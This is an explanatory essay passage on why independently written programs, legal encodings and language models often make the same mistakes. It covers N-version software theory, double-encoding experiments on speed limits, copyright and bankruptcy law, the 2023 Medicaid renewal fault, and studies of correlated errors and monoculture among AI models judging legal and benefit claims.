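An ambiguous specification affects everyone who reads it, but the harm depends on how the readers divide. If half the teams take "received in the month" one way and half the other, d is 50% and a vote is no better than tossing a coin. If the wrong meaning is the more natural one, most teams will choose it and the vote will usually be wrong. Cai and colleagues think the unclear early specification caused some of the faults that appeared only in the NASA project, but Knight and Leveson did not think their specification caused the faults their students shared.

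The mistakes that remain after testing may look more alike than the ones programmers originally made. About half of the 45 faults in the interceptor programs involved two or more programs. One possible reason, Knight and Leveson suggest, is that tests and compilers catch one-off slips more easily than shared misunderstandings. In their reply to critics, they also cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

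Programs can also fail together when their authors made different mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced some coincident failures in students' programs to seemingly unrelated errors, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. They eventually saw that some unusual inputs cause difficulty at several stages of the solution.

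Two wages in July could do the same in the benefit example. One team's program adds both wages and pays £100. Another team's program assigns each wage to the correct month, but a separate check for undeclared jobs stops any claim with two wages in one month, so it pays nothing. Both programs get the claim wrong, but the mistakes in their code are different.

Whether the wrong answers are identical matters when the programs vote. If two programs both pay £100 and a third correctly pays £400, the wrong answer wins. If they pay £100, £0 and £400, there is no majority. Eckhardt and Lee count both outcomes as failures, because a flight-control system may have no safe way to stop and wait for help. A benefits agency can pass a claim to an official when there is no majority, so different mistakes do less harm there than identical ones.

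Brilliant and colleagues thought that minor differences in how the teams worked would do little to reduce these correlated failures, though larger ones might do more.

### Giving the teams different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that deliberately work in different ways, for example with different languages or testing methods. Each method has its own difficulty for each claim, dA(x) for method A and dB(x) for method B. The chance that both programs fail on a claim is now dA(x) × dB(x), and averaging over all claims gives:

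Chance that both programs fail = E[dA] × E[dB] + Cov(dA, dB)

A covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if claims that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other, and negative if they tend to be easy under the other. When it is negative, the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose 10% of claims are hard for each method, and each has a 20% chance of failing on a claim that is hard for it. How often both fail on the same claim then depends on how many claims are hard for both.

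| Share of A's hard claims that are also hard for B | Both programs fail | Compared with independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.4% | 10 times as often |
| Half | 0.2% | 5 times as often |
| One in ten | 0.04% | Equally often |
| None | 0% | Never |

The covariance is negative only if fewer than one in ten of A's hard claims are also hard for B, which means that a claim that is hard under method A must be easier than average under method B. This is unlikely when both teams start from the same statute, because a wage that arrives early is awkward to handle in any programming language. Littlewood and Miller found a positive covariance in the interceptor experiment. They found a negative one in another experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case contrived and see no way, at present, to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project.

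Even a positive covariance can be an improvement. If the two methods are equally reliable and difficulty varies equally under both, the covariance can't be larger than the variance it replaces, so a pair of programs written by different methods does at least as well as a pair written by the same method. Littlewood and Miller also considered systems that fail only if every version fails. If all else is equal, it is best to use every available method in such a system and spread the versions as evenly as possible among them.

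Majority voting has no such guarantee. Suppose early wages, sick pay and back pay each affect a separate 1% of claims. Programs written with method A always get early wages and sick pay wrong, those written with method B get early wages and back pay wrong, and those written with method C get sick pay and back pay wrong. Each program fails on 2% of claims. If one program of each kind votes, two of the three are wrong on each type of claim, so the majority fails on 3%, whereas three programs written with method A would fail on only 2%.

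A different but much less reliable method can also cancel out the benefit. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, concluded that existing knowledge did not support any strong general recommendation about how to make versions more diverse.

### Several versions or one good one

An agency that can afford three programs could instead spend the same money on making one program as good as possible. *N-version design versus one good version* (Hatton, 1997) argued for several versions, especially where failure is expensive. Hatton accepted that versions do not fail independently, but he thought three of ordinary quality would still be better than a single state-of-the-art program.

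Whether he is right depends on how much the extra money would improve a single program. In the interceptor experiment, voting among three programs cut failures by a factor of about 19. To match that, one program with three times the budget would have to be about 19 times as reliable as an ordinary one. If voting only halved the number of failures, a single program would need to be twice as reliable.

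There are good reasons to doubt that money can buy a 19-fold improvement. Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of IBM systems in which a third of the faults would each have appeared only about once in 5,000 years of use. Proving that a program is reliable is also slow. To be 99% confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000 cases, testers must run about 4,600 realistic cases without a failure.

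But Hatton also assumed that the advantage of voting grows as the programs improve. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design versus one good version*, tested this on data from two earlier experiments. They simulated a better development process by removing the worst interceptor programs one at a time. The gain from voting fell from 19-fold to 7-fold without the worst four programs, then rose to 47-fold without the worst nine and 92-fold without the worst fifteen. This broadly supports Hatton, although, judging by the published rates, the last figure is based on only about four coincident failures.

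The NASA programs that Eckhardt and colleagues tested showed nearly the opposite pattern. The researchers ran them in six situations with different combinations of failed sensors. Voting only about halved the failure rate in the situation where single programs were most reliable, with 38 failures per million cases. It cut the rate by a factor of 64 in the situation where single programs failed about 6,400 times per million. Littlewood and colleagues accept that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. They conclude that the advantage of voting can grow or shrink as programs improve, and that it is very hard to predict which will happen.

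The difficulty function helps to explain why. In the example with 10% hard claims, voting cuts failures from 2% for a single program to 1.04% for the majority, a factor of 1.9. If better training halves the chance of failing on a hard claim, voting cuts failures from 1% to 0.28%, a factor of 3.6, so better programs gain more from voting in this example.

If the teams had also made slips on 2% of the easy claims, a single program would fail on 3.8% of all claims and a majority of the three on 1.15%, which is 3.3 times less often. Testing that removed those slips would make every program more reliable, but voting would then reduce failures only by a factor of 1.9, because only the hard claims would still cause failures. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off between the programs' reliability and their diversity.

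Keeping teams apart can also make mistaken requirements harder to catch, a risk that these calculations leave out. Airbus used separately written programs in its A320, A330 and A340, but Boeing decided against them for the 777. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing did so because the method would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers, which is an important way of catching such mistakes. A benefits agency would run the same risk if it kept its teams independent by stopping programmers from talking to the lawyers who could tell them that a requirement doesn't match the law.

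## What happens when separate teams turn the same law into code?

The programmers in the earlier experiments worked from a specification someone else had written. A team that starts from the law itself also has to decide what the law means. An agency could check for misreadings by having two teams encode the same law separately and comparing their programs (double encoding). The comparison reveals a misreading only if the teams read the law differently. In experiments, separate teams have disagreed widely on some points and made the same mistakes on others.

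### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti presented an experiment on speed limits, which are among the simplest rules in law. Fifty-two programmers, working separately, each wrote a program to detect speeding and issue mock tickets. They all used the same two data sets, one of a Toyota Prius's speed during an hour-long commute and one of the speed limits.

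Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the programmers as third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, who had two weeks for the task. The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law". They also wrote a detailed specification for other students to follow. A computer scientist and a lawyer checked the specification, and the researchers explained it aloud to one group.

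The number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*. Looking back on the experiment, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) say in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that a typical driver could have received more than 500 tickets in an hour. The police stationed at most two cars on that route on a given day, and often none.

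The programmers had exact speeds and limits, but they still had to decide what counts as one offence. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second in a 50 mph zone. A car travels at 53 mph for 60 seconds, slows to 49 mph for two seconds, then returns to 53 mph for another 40 seconds.

| How the program counts offences | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above the limit | 100 |
| Every unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 |
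| Every journey with any speeding | 1 |
| Only speeds more than 5 mph above the limit | 0 |

Drivers and police rarely had to settle this when an officer took a single reading with a speed gun. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the programmers also had to choose between punishing every violation and tolerating small ones. Some tolerance made practical sense, because hills pushed the car over the limit even when the driver had set the cruise control to it.

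With results this far apart, many of the programs must have been wrong, whichever reading of the law is correct. The range also makes the problem easy to find, because an agency that compared a program issuing 500 tickets with one issuing none would immediately ask why. An agency with only one program would not have had that warning.

When asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one of the programmers said no, and the other wanted a secret exemption for herself. The researchers advised against leaving the coding of law to outside contractors, because details that seem minor can require a decision from someone with the authority to make rules.

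### Three lawyers' versions of the Copyright Act

In late 2020, three research assistants in Australia also produced very different encodings of the same law, even though they had legal training. The West Point students had none, which might explain some of the variation in their encodings. In the first week, the assistants separately encoded four exceptions in the Copyright Act that allow people to use protected work for purposes such as research or news reporting. They used a formal language, defining the terms each rule depends on and then combining them in if–then statements.

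In the second week, the coders met for two hours to agree on key terms, then separately encoded three other sections of the Act. The researchers measured how many terms and rules each pair of coders had in common, then measured again after tidying the files, for example by standardising names and verb tenses.

| | Terms in common | Rules in common |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, as submitted | 4% | 0% |
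| Week 1, after tidying | 40% | 17% |
| Week 2, as submitted | 58% | 1% |
| Week 2, after tidying | 85% | 39% |

Much of the disagreement was only about form. One coder treated "research or study" as a single term, for instance, while another split it into two. A coder can also write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or two without changing the result. An agency that compared the text of two encodings would therefore find many differences that affect nobody. It would learn more by running both on the same claims and comparing the payments.

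Other differences came from the law itself, which contained vague words, possibly incomplete lists, and provisions that overlapped with other parts of the Act. Tidying the files could not settle what these provisions meant.

The meeting probably made the encodings more alike, though with only three coders and different sections each week, it is hard to say by how much. More similar encodings are not necessarily more accurate. Suppose two teams encoding the invented benefit agree in advance to use the term "wages dated in the month". That settles which month an early wage belongs to, so both programs will pay the claimant £100. An agency that wants to use a second encoding as a check should let the teams choose their legal terms separately, even though comparing the results will then take longer.

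Double encoding is also slow. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) cites anecdotal evidence from large projects that an experienced coder can encode four or five pages of law a day. At that rate, one coder would take 40 to 50 working days to encode a 200-page Act, and a second encoding would take just as long.

### Fifteen teams and one bankruptcy provision

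The first two experiments had no answer key, so they measured disagreement better than error. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) used a law whose structure American courts do not dispute. Bankruptcy frees people from many debts, but section 523 of the US Bankruptcy Code lists debts that survive it. The teams received an excerpt covering three kinds: debts for fraud and similar wrongs, family support such as child maintenance, and certain education debts.

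The law treats each debt separately. Suppose a man owes child maintenance and also has to repay money he received for his education. He will still owe the maintenance after bankruptcy, but bankruptcy may clear the education debt if repaying it would cause him "undue hardship". A correct program therefore has to include questions about both debts and give advice on each.

Fifteen teams each wrote a program that asked a member of the public questions and gave advice. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists. The other six paired a computer scientist with a second- or third-year law student who had professional legal experience.

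| Team | Correct structure | Incorrect structure |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists only | 1 | 8 |
| Computer scientist and law student | 1 | 5 |

No error was unique to one kind of team, but the teams arrived at them in different ways. Several groups of computer scientists thought someone could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. Two of these groups noticed that this "doesn't seem right" but decided it followed from the text. Others thought anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy, so their programs ended the questions as soon as a user mentioned child support.

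The law students generally understood the provision, but their instructions to the programmers were incomplete. Most wrote an outline or drew a flowchart, and some of these didn't say what to do about a person with several debts. One flowchart ended as soon as the user reported a fraud debt. The programmers treated these documents as the specification, sometimes even when their partners later told them something different. In half the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing the program.

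Lawyers may still make a difference that the experiment was too small to detect. If including a law student had halved the error rate from 89% to 44%, the chance of five or more failures in six teams would have been only about 7%. An improvement that large is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one could easily have gone unnoticed. The participants were also students who had at most five hours, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to large commercial projects with long timetables.

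Both successful teams worked through the law together. In the pair of computer scientists, one partner thought the three kinds of debt depended on one another. The other looked up the provision, found an explanation from the National Consumer Law Center, a non-profit organisation, and persuaded the first that the debts were separate. Pairs who divided the legal research had no such arguments because each partner accepted whatever the other reported. The successful mixed team kept returning to the law as it worked, and the law student learned enough about programming to write instructions in a form close to code.

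The experiment did not test double encoding directly, because the disagreements were within a team. But it suggests why comparing programs could help. When partners disagreed, someone went back to the law and took the answer from there rather than from either partner's work.

### Five strict readings of "undue hardship"

The excerpt also contained the phrase "undue hardship", which has no single settled meaning. Most American appeal courts use the Brunner test to decide whether repayment would cause undue hardship. The debtor must prove that repaying would prevent her from maintaining a minimal standard of living, that this is likely to last for much of the repayment period, and that she has made a genuine effort to repay. Courts in two regions use a more lenient test, which weighs all relevant circumstances.

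All six law students recognised that the phrase was ambiguous. One refused to let the program interpret it and told users to see a lawyer. The other five teams each made the standard stricter than the one judges apply. Three used only the Brunner test, and two combined it with the lenient test in a way no court has.

The Brunner test is the correct one in most of the country, so choosing it was only part of the problem. The teams also replaced its vaguer language with conditions easier to program. Many of the law students turned "minimal standard of living" into an income below the federal poverty line, which the researchers put at about $30,000 for a household of four. Courts have cancelled the loans of people who earned more than that. Another program asked whether the user would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities", but judges have allowed debtors small comforts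 such as a television or a pet.

These teams wrote strict programs although nobody had told them to. The law students believed that software needed clear categories, and the clearest ones they could find were also the harshest. An agency comparing the five programs would have seen that they generally leaned towards strictness, and could easily have mistaken this for agreement about the law.

The computer scientists made different mistakes, some of which appeared in several programs. Six of their nine programs asked users whether repayment would cause "undue hardship", which left people to interpret the phrase for themselves. Two others used disability law's definition, which concerns the burden on employers, because their programmers found it when they searched for the phrase online. The ninth program treated all education debt as impossible to cancel.

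Few of the computer scientists saw these problems. Sixteen of the 19 were willing to put their program on a legal advice website, and 15 would have let court clerks use it to decide cases. Four of the six law students accepted its use on a website, but none accepted its use by clerks to decide cases.

### The household error in Medicaid

The mistake about separate debts closely resembles the Medicaid renewal fault of 2023, which affected government software in use in 29 states and Washington, D.C.

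Federal rules require a state to try to renew each person's coverage from information it already holds before asking for a form. A correct system renews each household member who qualifies and asks for more information only about the rest. The faulty systems automatically renewed either the whole household or nobody.

| Household | Correct system | Faulty system |
|---|---|---|
| One adult who qualifies | Renews the adult | Renews the adult |
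| Mother and son, both qualify | Renews both | Renews both |
| Mother over her limit, son under his | Renews the son and asks about the mother | Asks about both |
| Mother and son, both over their limits | Asks about both | Asks about both |

The two systems differ only in the third row. A tester who tried only single adults and families with similar eligibility would find nothing wrong. A test that included a mixed household might still pass, because a tester who had misread the rule would expect the system to ask about both.

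The fault may have existed for years before it did much damage. From March 2020 to March 2023, states received extra federal money during the pandemic on condition that they kept almost everyone enrolled. During that time, a child whom the system failed to renew would rarely have lost cover. When ordinary renewals resumed in April 2023, eligible people began to lose cover because of the same fault.

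On 30 August 2023 CMS, the federal Medicaid agency, wrote to all the states about the problem and gave them two weeks to report whether their systems were affected. States with the fault had to stop removing people because of it, restore coverage to those who had already lost it, and fix their systems or use a temporary workaround. Once CMS knew what to ask, it could ask every state the same question, even though their systems differed.

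### Common difficulty or common authorship?

Thirty systems could share a mistake because the rule is easy to misread, or because the same people built many of them. The first explanation is plausible because Medicaid eligibility is determined for each person but depends on household income, and families often apply on one form. A programmer could easily write code that renews coverage by household instead of by person, just as the bankruptcy teams treated a debtor's separate debts as one question. In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, mixed households would then be difficult cases, which many separate teams get wrong.

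The second explanation is plausible too, because one contractor holds eligibility-system contracts in 25 states. If it reused a design or code, it could have copied a mistake from one state's system to another's.

The totals rule out the simplest version of this explanation, because at least five of the 30 affected systems were outside the contractor's 25 states, even if all 25 had the fault. At least four of the contractor's states must also have been affected, since only 26 of the 51 jurisdictions (the states and Washington, D.C.) are outside its group. If the fault had nothing to do with the contractor, we would expect about 15 of its states to be among the 30.

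An overlap well above 15 would be evidence of common authorship, but not proof. A company may maintain a system that another firm designed, and contracts change hands. States that use the same contractor may also have similar rules or older equipment. The best evidence would come from the systems themselves, such as identical renewal code in several states or requirements that several states copied from one document.

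The two causes require different precautions. If the contractor spread the fault, a state could reduce its risk by having a different firm write a second version of the renewal rule. If the rule itself misled programmers, the second firm might well make the same mistake. Both causes could also have contributed, with one firm misreading a difficult rule and then reusing its answer.

### When would a second encoding expose the mistake?

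The bankruptcy experiment gives a rough idea of how likely two programs are to both be wrong. Its 15 programs form 105 possible pairs. In 78 of them, both programs have an incorrect structure. In 26, only one does, and in the remaining pair both are correct. An agency that picked two of these programs at random would therefore have a 74% chance of getting two faulty ones.

The agency might still discover the problem, because two faulty programs can fail in different ways. If one ends the questions after child support and the other links fraud to student loans, they will give different advice to some debtors. The agency would then know that something was wrong, even though neither program was correct. If both programs stopped after child support, comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

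Double encoding is therefore most useful when a law leaves several natural readings open and the teams have not already agreed on one. The speed limit met both conditions, and the double wage in the invented benefit does too if programmers are as divided over it as the caseworkers were. Double encoding is least useful when one wrong reading comes more naturally than the right one, or when both teams take their terms, definitions or design from the same source. Putting a lawyer on each team would not necessarily stop both teams from making the same mistake, since five law students separately made "undue hardship" too strict.

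Someone also has to compare the versions. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) describes how the vote-counting law in New South Wales, Australia, was ambiguous about which transfer of votes came last when several candidates won at once. The official specification explained the rule in both prose and pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps), and the two contradicted each other. The certified software followed the defective reading and changed the result of a council election.

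When two encodings of a law disagree, an agency can find out how much the difference matters before it asks a lawyer or a court to settle it. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* used the complete data from Italy's 2022 general election to run every reading of the electoral law that a program could follow, then traced each affected seat to a named person. A benefits agency could similarly run both encodings on last year's claims and list everyone whose payment would change.

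When the encodings agree, the agency needs an outside check. A French tax program called Mlang passed all 476 usable test cases for 2018, which lawyers had written for the tax administration. That is strong evidence that the program matches the administration's understanding of the law, but the tests would not reveal a misreading the lawyers shared. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), which deals with the legal status of small and medium-sized firms in Korea, finds the same limitation in earlier projects, which compared their encodings with official software, calculators, other encodings or a single official outcome. This paper instead compares encoded rules with independent records of real outcomes.

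For the invented benefit, the agency could run both programs on cases a tribunal has already decided about people with two wages in one month, and check the results against the tribunal's decisions. Ordinary decisions by the agency's own staff would be a weaker test. In Norway, years of such decisions would have confirmed the wrong rule on benefits abroad.

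## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

An agency could also skip the encoding and ask a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to read the statute and decide each claim. It could then give the same claim to a second company's model and look into any disagreement. This check is less useful the more often both models make the same mistake.

An encoded rule gives the same claim the same answer every time, but a language model may not. The model writes its reply a word or part of a word at a time, choosing from several likely continuations, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. A small change in the question's wording can also change the answer. A model's decisions therefore have noise, as caseworkers' do, and they can also share a bias.

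Suppose the agency runs a model 100 times on the invented claim with two July wages. The model pays £100 in 70 runs and the correct £400 in the other 30. Its average payment is £190, so its bias is −£210, and its noise has a standard deviation of about £137. The average squared error is 63,000, which lies between the five caseworkers' 58,000 and the program's 90,000.

The agency might try to remove the noise by running the model many times on each claim and using the most common answer. That answer would nearly always be £100, the same as the program's, so the average squared error would rise to almost 90,000. The agency would also pay more to run the model than the program.

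### How often the answer changes

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three leading models of the time on 500 American appeal cases that had divided the judges. An AI model summarised each case in five paragraphs and changed the names. The researchers then ran each of the three models 20 times on every summary to get an answer on who should win. They set the temperature to zero, which should make a model choose the most likely continuation every time. Even so, the answer changed between runs on 10.6% of the questions for Claude 3.5, 43% for GPT-4o and 50.4% for Gemini 1.5.

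A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in the weight they gave to each argument, as two judges' opinions might. Different models also tended to be inconsistent on different questions, with correlations between their stability of only 0.12 to 0.18.

Models tend to give inconsistent verdicts on only a few cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models compared pairs of answers on 29 tasks, and about one verdict in seven would have changed on a rerun. On many tasks the verdict never changed, while on others it was close to a coin toss. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a specialised grading model, Jev, that changed 2.9% of its verdicts at least once in five passes over one set of answers. Every change came where the model put the chance of a pass between 40% and 60%. An agency could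 send claims to an official when a model's answers differ between runs.

Harder questions usually produce more noise. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 16 models on an easier and a harder set of questions. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, seven models changed their verdict at least 1.5 times as often on the harder set as on the easier one. Two of the most advanced, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed theirs less often.

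Rephrasing a question can change a model's answer as much as repeating it can. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, asked 15 models whether insurance policies covered 138 invented losses, and worded each question nine ways. One version asked for "yes or no", another for "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed that the policy covered the loss. These small changes could reverse a model's conclusion. The models' answers were at best moderately correlated with those of 1,338 people who answered similar questions.

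The claimant's own words can also sway a model. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had four AI models act as advocates, writing arguments for both sides of 15 disputed cases, and 20 model set-ups act as judges. Each advocate was assigned to a side at random, so if it won more than half the time, the reason was its writing and not the facts. The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of cases, depending on the judge. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90%.

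A judge should be open to good arguments, so some of this is desirable. But two claimants with the same wages and payday could receive different amounts because one had help with her letter.

### Consistent and wrong

Rerunning a model on the same question shows how much its answers vary, but not whether it consistently makes the same mistake. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) describes a test in which models answered 30 questions about contracts 12 times each. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right all 12 times on 21 of them. A smaller model, Qwen 3.5 4B, was right all 12 times on 17 and gave the same wrong answer all 12 times on two others. Someone who checked only whether Qwen's answers stayed the same would have counted those two as successes.

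A second company's model may make the same mistake. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test, GPT-4o agreed with Claude 3.5 in 79% of answers but with the court in only 54%, and Claude agreed with the court in 53%. Both models therefore differed from the court in about 36% of answers, compared with the 22% expected if their errors had been independent.

The summaries may have favoured one side by accident, which would have pushed both models the same way. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also suggest that similar legal texts and training methods lead models to similar answers. Since the judges had disagreed, the court's decision is a debatable standard for judging the models' answers.

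In Poland, local boards decide whether a disabled person needs constant or long-term help, which can entitle the family to substantial support. Under the regulations, this depends on whether the person can meet their "basic life needs" without assistance. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave fictional cases of autism, ADHD and dyslexia to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

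| Who decided | Average number of people granted support, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Models | 3.6 |
| Physicians | 3.7 |
| Psychologists | 5.4 |

The physicians and psychologists rated the people's functioning about equally, so they probably disagreed about what the rule meant. Most psychologists counted emotional, social and communication needs as basic. Most physicians thought mainly of eating, dressing, moving about and similar tasks, and most models defined basic needs the same way. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, listed communication among the basic needs, but it did not grant support more often as a result.

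Wodziński and colleagues had no official answer to compare these decisions with, and their samples were small. But if the psychologists' reading is correct, an agency that consulted several companies' models would often find that they refused the same people. The law students who wrote bankruptcy programs also worked independently and made "undue hardship" too strict in much the same way.

### How a better system can leave everyone worse off

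A monoculture exists when many decisions depend on one system, or on systems that make the same mistakes. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's crops if every field contains the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a monoculture can do harm without any such disaster, even when the shared system is more accurate than what it replaces.

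In one model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a software company. The software is more accurate than the staff, but it gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, one outstanding and two equally ordinary.

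| Who ranks the candidates | Outstanding candidate first | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own staff | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| The shared software | 70% | 15% | 15% |

If both firms rely on their staff, the first to hire has a 60% chance of choosing the outstanding candidate. If it misses her, the second firm has a 70% chance of hiring her. Its staff rank her first 60% of the time. They rank her second another 20% of the time, and in half of those cases the first firm has already hired the person ranked above her. The chance that one of the firms hires her is therefore 60% plus 40% × 70%, or 88%.

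If both firms use the software, they hire the top two people on the same list. Neither firm hires her whenever the software ranks her third, so she gets hired only 85% of the time.

| What the firms use | Each firm's chance of hiring her | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their staff | 44% | 88% |
| One uses the software | 50.5% with the software, 40.5% without | 91% |
| Both use the software | 42.5% | 85% |

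A firm does better by buying the software whatever its rival does. Buying raises the firm's chance from 44% to 50.5% if the rival relies on staff, and from 40.5% to 42.5% if the rival has the software. So both firms buy it, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance instead of the 44% it would have if both relied on staff. If only one firm went back to staff, its chance would fall to 40.5%.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that there is always some more accurate system that creates this trap if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings put different people at the top, each ranking's top choice must be better on average than its second choice. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when the firm that hires before it uses a less accurate ranking.

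Sharing the software also does harm only if its advantage is modest. If it ranked the outstanding candidate third only 10% of the time, one of the firms would hire her 90% of the time and sharing would be an improvement. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the losses are small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets an average value of 0.551 with the shared software and 0.552 with its own staff. In another example, the loss is about 4%. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference.

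In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that the best possible set of choices is worth at most twice what firms achieve by each pursuing its own interest, however many firms and rankings there are. The proof assumes, roughly, that every source of rankings is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If a source systematically ranks good candidates below bad ones, the loss can be unlimited.

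The trap applies most directly to employers, landlords and lenders, who compete with one another and whose rejected applicants can try elsewhere. A benefits claimant usually has only one agency to apply to, but the reason for the loss is still relevant. The second firm's independent judgment was valuable because it could catch the first firm's mistake.

### Measuring how alike the errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The data come from Helm and HuggingFace, two public rankings of language models based on thousands of multiple-choice questions.

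| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, if both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

After the researchers allowed for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than company. The published estimates imply that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each model is one standard deviation more accurate, the figure rises to 74%. The mistakes that more accurate models still make are therefore more alike. This fits the experiment in which AI coding agents wrote more reliable programs than students but gained less from voting.

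Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none.

These figures describe pairs of models. An agency that wants a panel also needs to know how much each extra member adds. Suppose N judges each estimate a payment, every judge's error has variance v, and any two errors have correlation r. By the same reasoning that gave the variance of the number of wrong decisions, the error in their average estimate has a variance of:

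(v / N) × (1 + (N − 1) r)

The average of k fully independent judges would have an error variance of v / k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of judges, the number of independent ones that would carry as much information as the panel:

Effective number of judges = N / (1 + (N − 1) r)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured r for four small models by running copies of each on questions with two possible answers. Copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, so ten copies count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between different models was 0.40.

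The next table adds the three models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal test. Their published rates of agreement imply an average error correlation of about 0.48.

| Correlation of errors | Three judges count as | Ten judges count as | However many judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.40 (different small models) | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.48 (three models on legal cases) | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
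| 0.68 (copies of one small model) | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 (one program, run repeatedly) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is 1 / r, which the formula approaches as N grows. A thousand copies of one model would therefore be hardly more useful than ten. Begin and colleagues found the same in a simulated betting market where copies of one model traded on the answers. The market was right 66% to 70% of the time whether it had five copies or 40, while a single copy was right 70% of the time.

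Begin and colleagues also looked for causes. Developers often finish a model by training it to give answers people prefer, and in one family of models this step raised the correlation among copies from 0.56 to 0.80. A higher temperature lowered the correlation, but the highest setting also cut accuracy from about 70% to 62%. Giving each copy a different role, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear loss of accuracy. The researchers took their questions from a test of popular misconceptions, which may exaggerate how alike models are in general.

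The effective number also leaves out any error that is the same in every case. Correlation measures only how errors vary around their average, so a panel could have a high effective number even if every judge underpaid every claimant by £50.

### Forecasts, and whether people copied them

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where people predict public events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three together would count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. Leaving out questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

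Part of this correlation arises because Spiro measured error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Everyone who forecasts an event shares its outcome, so some correlation is unavoidable. For example, two forecasters who said 50% every time would have identical errors and a correlation of 1, even if exactly half the events happened and both were therefore perfectly calibrated.

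Spiro also tested whether people had absorbed the models' errors. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and tracked the website's combined human forecast. The forecast moved towards what the models predicted, but it also moved towards what eventually happened. Once he allowed for that, he could not detect any separate influence from the models.

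This is weak evidence that people resist copying. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus also attracts practised forecasters, whose combined predictions were much more accurate than any of the models'. An official with a hundred claims to decide might defer to a model more readily.

### Alike compared with what?

All these measurements compare the models with an assumption about how independent judges would behave. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show that the result can depend heavily on which assumption the researcher picks. Garg had worked on the study of shared wrong answers, and Raghavan on the hiring model.

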